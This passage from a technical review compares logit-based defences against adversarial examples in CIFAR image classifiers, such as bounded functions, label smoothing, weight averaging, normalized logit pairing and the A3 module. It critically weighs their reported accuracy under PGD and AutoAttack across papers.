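The network applies $g$ to each final score $z$ and multiplies the result by a fixed number γ to get the logit. The function reaches a maximum of about 1.2 at $z = 2.4$, then falls back towards 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the true class's logit is as large as possible and the others are as small as possible, so training pushes the true class's score up to 2.4 and the others down to −2.4, but no further. With γ at 1, the largest gap between the true class's logit and the others is 2.4, which gives the true class a probability of 0.55 when there are ten classes.

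In trained networks, the largest scores were about 2.4 at every γ that Kanai and colleagues tried. When they let training adjust γ, its value grew and the function no longer improved robustness.

A function that decreases past its peak could also mislead a gradient attack, because the gradient there points the wrong way. Kanai and colleagues checked this by replacing the function with tanh, computing the attack on that altered network, and testing the resulting images on the original. This attack was no more effective than the ordinary one against adversarially trained networks, but against networks trained on clean images it was more effective at perturbation limits above 10/255.

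The main experiments used PGD with 100 steps, SPSA and Square Attack, but not the full AutoAttack. Under PGD, the bounded function gave the best results on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under Square Attack, which uses random search.

| Network and training images | No constraint | Squeezing | Smoothing | Bounded function | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
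| 18 layers, clean | 0.3% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 31.7% | – |
| 18 layers, adversarial | 54.5% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 53.8% | 55.3% |
| Wide, clean | 0.2% | 30.2% | 38.4% | 30.8% | – |
| Wide, adversarial | 59.7% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 59.4% |

Kanai and colleagues conclude from the results on clean training images that logit constraints do more than obscure gradients. The constraints did make Square Attack, a random search, less successful. But Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps, so it can stop at a local maximum, as gradient-based attacks can, and all these figures are upper bounds on robustness. An attack with varied starting points broke Fu and colleagues' more strongly smoothed network almost completely.

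When the networks were trained on adversarial images, the constraints changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and the bounded function made the 18-layer network slightly worse. The bounded function did better under SPSA, raising accuracy from 56.6% to 58.7% on the 18-layer network and from 60.6% to 62.3% on the wide one. Even these gains are uncertain, because Kanai and colleagues tuned the strength of each constraint separately for each attack, training one network per setting, while ordinary adversarial training had no equivalent setting to tune. Picking the best of several runs favours the constrained networks even if the constraint has no effect.

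The bounded function had a much larger effect on how strongly the convolutional layers can amplify a perturbation. The average fell from 17.1 with adversarial training alone to 4.4 with the function added, compared with 13.3 for TRADES. This further suggests that the average is a poor measure of robustness.

### Smoothed labels in adversarial training

Label smoothing is the simplest logit penalty to add. Pang and colleagues measured its effect most cleanly, by changing only the smoothing strength.

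| Smoothing strength | 18 layers, clean | 18 layers, PGD | 18 layers, AutoAttack | Wide, clean | Wide, PGD | Wide, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 82.69% | 54.04% | 48.76% | 85.96% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 82.73% | 54.22% | 49.20% | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 82.51% | 54.34% | 49.24% | 85.99% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
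| 0.4 | 82.39% | 54.13% | 48.83% | 86.19% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

Smoothing raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.25 to 0.81 points and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. All eight smoothed networks beat their baseline, which suggests a real effect, but there are only two baseline networks, with four comparisons sharing each one. On the wide network, accuracy under PGD keeps rising up to a smoothing strength of 0.4, but accuracy under AutoAttack peaks at 0.2. Pang and colleagues warn that smoothing can mask gradients, so they recommend careful evaluation.

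They attribute the improvement to better calibration. An adversarially trained network classifies only 80% to 85% of clean images correctly, so training it on labels that give one class 100% probability makes it more confident than its accuracy justifies.

The logit gaps may explain why the effect is so small. With ten classes and a strength of 0.2, the best gap is about 3.6. Most gaps in Seguin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks were already small on test images, so a limit of 3.6 would affect only the images that were already easy for the network to classify.

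The gain also fades when other settings improve. Pang and colleagues replaced the network's standard activation function with Softplus, which is smoother. With that change, label smoothing at 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.70% to 53.01% on the wide 34-layer network. On a network twice as wide, it raised accuracy only from 53.64% to 53.66%, and smoothing at 0.2 lowered accuracy to 53.39%.

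### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is the loss of robustness on test images late in adversarial training. Accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, and clean accuracy on the test images often rises too, so the problem is easy to miss without running an attack on the test images.

Liu and colleagues recorded each 18-layer network when it did best under PGD and again after 120 passes through the training images. The last row shows their own method, which averages weights and pairs normalized logits.

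| Training | Clean, best → final | AutoAttack, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.28 → 85.62% | 46.33 → 41.36% |
| ALP | 79.74 → 81.45% | 46.13 → 41.88% |
| TRADES | 82.39 → 83.04% | 48.04 → 46.80% |
| Weight averaging and normalized pairing | 80.96 → 82.84% | 48.80 → 47.97% |

Adversarial training lost almost five points. Stopping early avoids this loss without extra computation, and Pang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which early stopping alone matched nearly all the improvements others had proposed. The original TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after reducing the learning rate.

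Late in Seguin and colleagues' long training run, the logits grew large on the training images, as one would expect if hard labels cause part of the problem. Hard labels keep rewarding larger gaps between logits, even on images that the network has already learned, while softer labels limit the gap.

But shrinking the logits is not enough to prevent robust overfitting. ALP directly pushes them to be smaller and still lost 4.3 points, whereas TRADES lost 1.2. One difference is that ALP keeps the hard label as the target for the adversarial image and adds pairing, while TRADES uses the network's probabilities for the clean image as a soft label. This fits the hard-label explanation, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

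#### Labels from the network itself

Self-distillation makes this idea explicit by taking soft labels from the network's own predictions. In its simplest form, the target mixes the true label with the predicted probabilities. For the cat picture, an equal mixture gives 0.93 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.01 for "truck", whereas uniform smoothing would give "dog" and "truck" equal values.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes self-guided label smoothing, whose developers found that hard labels often lead to robust overfitting. In Seguin and colleagues' experiments on copying logits, a student network lost most of its robustness when they shuffled the order of the wrong classes. Self-guided label smoothing is consistent with this result because its self-distilled labels preserve that order, which uniform smoothing discards.

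Pang and colleagues report each network at the point in training where it performed best under PGD, so their results do not show whether uniform smoothing prevents robust overfitting. A penalty that helped mainly late in training would show little benefit in this comparison.

#### Averaging the weights

Liu and colleagues reduce robust overfitting mainly by averaging weights. After each pass $n$, they replace the network's weights with a mixture of the previous averaged weights and the new ones:

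$$\theta'_n=\lambda_n\theta'_{n-1}+(1-\lambda_n)\theta_n,\qquad \lambda_n=\frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

The old weights count for 18% of the mixture after the first pass and 93% by pass 120, when the network can hardly change any more. This method continues training from the averaged weights, unlike methods that average weights only for the final network. It adds almost no computation.

For the wide network on CIFAR-100, weight averaging alone added 5.5 points under AutoAttack, and normalized pairing added only 0.6 more. On CIFAR-10, normalized pairing added more than weight averaging did. The value of an output term therefore depends heavily on the dataset and the rest of the training method.

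### Aligning the direction of the logits

Liu and colleagues designed normalized pairing because ALP had lowered clean accuracy too much. They argue that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so requiring equal logits for both is unreasonable. A test on 18-layer networks without weight averaging isolates the effect of their pairing term.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
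|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.28% | 50.29% | 46.33% | 58.48% | 23.85% |
| With ALP | 79.74% | 52.37% | 46.13% | 57.29% | 23.57% |
| With normalized pairing | 84.77% | 51.56% | 46.60% | 58.88% | 24.82% |

On CIFAR-10, normalized pairing avoided ALP's loss of clean accuracy and gained 0.3 points under AutoAttack over adversarial training alone, too little to distinguish from chance. On CIFAR-100 it gained one point. Liu and colleagues call the improvements over ALP significant, but the CIFAR-10 improvement is only 0.47 points, based on one reported result for each method.

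Like the comparison with weight averaging, this is evidence against the view that ALP works by shrinking the logits. Testing ALP with the same confidence weighting would have shown how much of the difference comes from that weighting.

Liu and colleagues also compared normalized pairing with TRADES on the wide network, adding weight averaging to both. Normalized pairing was about as robust under AutoAttack, with 53.83% accuracy against 53.73% for TRADES. Its clean accuracy was about three points higher, at 85.04% against 82.08%.

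The term ignores the scale of the logits, but a network can still reduce it by adding the same large number to all of them. If the network adds 10 to every logit of the cat picture and its adversarial version, the vectors become (14, 12, 10) and (12, 13, 11), which point in almost the same direction, and the squared distance after normalizing falls from 0.33 to 0.014. The attack still succeeds, and cross-entropy does not discourage the shift because softmax gives the same output with or without it. Subtracting each vector's average before normalizing would remove the shift. Liu and colleagues do not report whether their networks' logits shifted in this way.

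### Output terms in single-step training

Single-step adversarial training uses one gradient step to make each adversarial training image, which saves most of the computation PGD requires. It can fail abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses all its robustness to multi-step ones. In *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025), a network trained with single steps from random starting points reached 37.07% accuracy under AutoAttack but finished at 0.00%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 73.81% to 83.82%.

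Later single-step methods prevent the collapse partly by comparing outputs. They start from a perturbation based on earlier passes, take a gradient step from there, and penalize the squared distance between the network's outputs at the two points. Liu and Ojha replace the squared distance with two divergences:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{start}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{start}}\,\|\,p_{\text{final}})$$

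The squared distance treats the two outputs equally, while unequal weights let the trainer favour one direction. Liu and Ojha set α to 50 and β to 20 on CIFAR-10, so that the final output mainly moves towards the starting one. An extended version adds a third divergence, with a weight of 20, between the final output and the output for the clean image. As with TRADES, adding the same constant to every logit has no effect on either version.

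The table shows each 18-layer network at its best point. The squared-distance method is FGSM-PGK, which Liu and Ojha used as their baseline.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | 82.65% | 53.39% | 48.93% |
| Single-step, squared distance | 81.58% | 56.08% | 49.51% |
| Single-step, two divergences | 81.43% | 56.88% | 49.73% |
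| Single-step, three divergences | 80.08% | 57.46% | 49.86% |

The full version gained 1.4 points over the squared distance under PGD but only 0.35 under AutoAttack, and lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.6 points under AutoAttack and lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy. The losses outweigh the gains if most of the images a system receives are clean.

The method's stability on a wide network is a better argument for it. With the squared distance, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.36% at its best to 40.25% at the end of training. With two divergences, it was 52.79% and 52.85% at those points, and with three it stayed at 53.04%. Liu and Ojha also claim a consistent advantage against stronger attacks, but this does not hold in their results for the wide network at a budget of 16/255. There, the squared-distance network kept 34.81% under AutoAttack at its best point,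 compared with 33.70% for two divergences and 34.59% for three.

#### Training time

Liu and Ojha say that divergences take longer to compute than a squared distance, but that their method needs about 95 passes through the training images instead of 110. Total computation also depends on the work per update. If the attack step and each compared output need their own forward and backward pass through the network, the three-divergence version needs four of these per update and the squared-distance version needs three. The three-divergence version would then take about 15% more computation over 95 passes through the images than the squared-distance version over 110. It would still take far less than multi-step training, which needs eleven forward and backward passes per update for a ten-step attack.

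Pang and colleagues tried label smoothing, which adds almost no training time, with two fast training methods at a strength of 0.1. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.06% to 44.50% for single-step training and from 45.66% to 45.91% for the "free" method, which reuses gradients. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points in both cases. These gains are as small as those in multi-step training.

### A contrastive logit loss

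The most elaborate recent design is A3, a module introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). It rescales the activations, the intermediate values inside the network, shortly before the final layer. A small learned mask sets how strongly each channel is scaled. The module can weaken the activations or, with the sign reversed, strengthen them. During training, the strengthened version serves as an example of what to avoid, and at test time the network uses only the weakened version.

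The logit term compares three logit vectors: $a$ for the adversarial image and $c$ for the clean image, both with weakened activations, and $b$ for the clean image with strengthened activations. Writing $s(\cdot,\cdot)$ for the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(a,c)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,c)/\tau}+e^{s(a,b)/\tau}}$$

The loss falls when the adversarial logits point in the same direction as the clean ones and away from the strengthened ones. The researchers set τ to 10. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the loss then stays between 0.60 and 0.80 and behaves almost like the difference between the two cosines. As with normalized pairing, the scale of the logits does not affect the loss, but adding the same constant to all of them does.

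A separate ranking loss penalizes the network when the adversarial image with weakened activations has a higher cross-entropy than the clean image with strengthened activations. The researchers adversarially trained an 18-layer network with each loss removed in turn.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| A3 with both losses | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
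| Without the logit loss | 83.57% | 58.02% | 46.70% |
| Without the ranking loss | 83.49% | 51.41% | 45.41% |

The logit loss adds 0.6 points to accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.8 points to clean accuracy, so most of A3's gain comes from its other parts.

A3 raises accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The gap between the attacks grows from 4.8 points to 11.4, which is a concern because it suggests that A3 makes PGD less effective. Replacing the smooth mask with an all-or-nothing one lowered accuracy by 6.4 points under PGD but by less than half a point under AutoAttack, so most of the smooth mask's apparent advantage disappears under the stronger attack.

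Smaller logits may be part of the reason. Weakened activations lowered the network's average confidence in its correct predictions on clean images from 84% to 71%. Less confident outputs can weaken an attack that uses cross-entropy loss, as they do with a logit penalty, but they have less effect on AutoAttack's targeted loss.

The module adds 2.4% to the parameters of the 18-layer network and 0.4% to its operations per image. The paper gives no training time. The two extra losses also need outputs for the clean image, which ordinary adversarial training does not compute, so each update should take roughly a tenth longer with a ten-step attack.

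### Comparing robust accuracy across papers

Each of these papers compares its method with a baseline that the same researchers trained. The following table lists those baselines, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second.

| Training | Researchers | 18 layers | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Pang and colleagues | 82.52 / 48.51% | 86.07 / 52.19% |
| Adversarial training | Liu and colleagues | 84.28 / 46.33% | 86.87 / 47.78% |
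| Adversarial training | A3 | 85.04 / 44.28% | 87.57 / 48.18% |
| Label smoothing, 0.2 | Pang and colleagues | 82.73 / 49.20% | 86.09 / 53.00% |
| TRADES | Pang and colleagues | – | 84.04 / 53.83% |
| Weight averaging, normalized pairing | Liu and colleagues | 80.96 / 48.80% | 85.04 / 53.83% |
| Three divergences | Liu and Ojha | 80.08 / 49.86% | 83.43 / 53.04% |
| A3 with both losses | A3 | 84.37 / 47.28% | 86.64 / 51.62% |

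Results for plain adversarial training differ between papers by more than four points on each network size, although Liu and colleagues' wide network has 32 layers and the others have 34. Pang and colleagues' version, with early stopping and no logit term, is more robust than A3 on both sizes. A3's baseline used the same weight decay, so the difference may come from robust overfitting. Its training ran for 25 passes after the first cut in the learning rate, whereas Pang and colleagues ran theirs for ten and kept the best network. However, A3's clean accuracy is higher.

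Accuracy under AutoAttack has also risen little among these methods since 2020. Liu and colleagues' wide network reached 53.83% in 2025, the same accuracy Pang and colleagues had obtained by retraining TRADES with a higher weight decay. Doubling the network's width and changing one detail of how the training attack normalizes its batches raised TRADES to 54.39%. All these networks were trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so the figures do not show what a defence could achieve with additional data.
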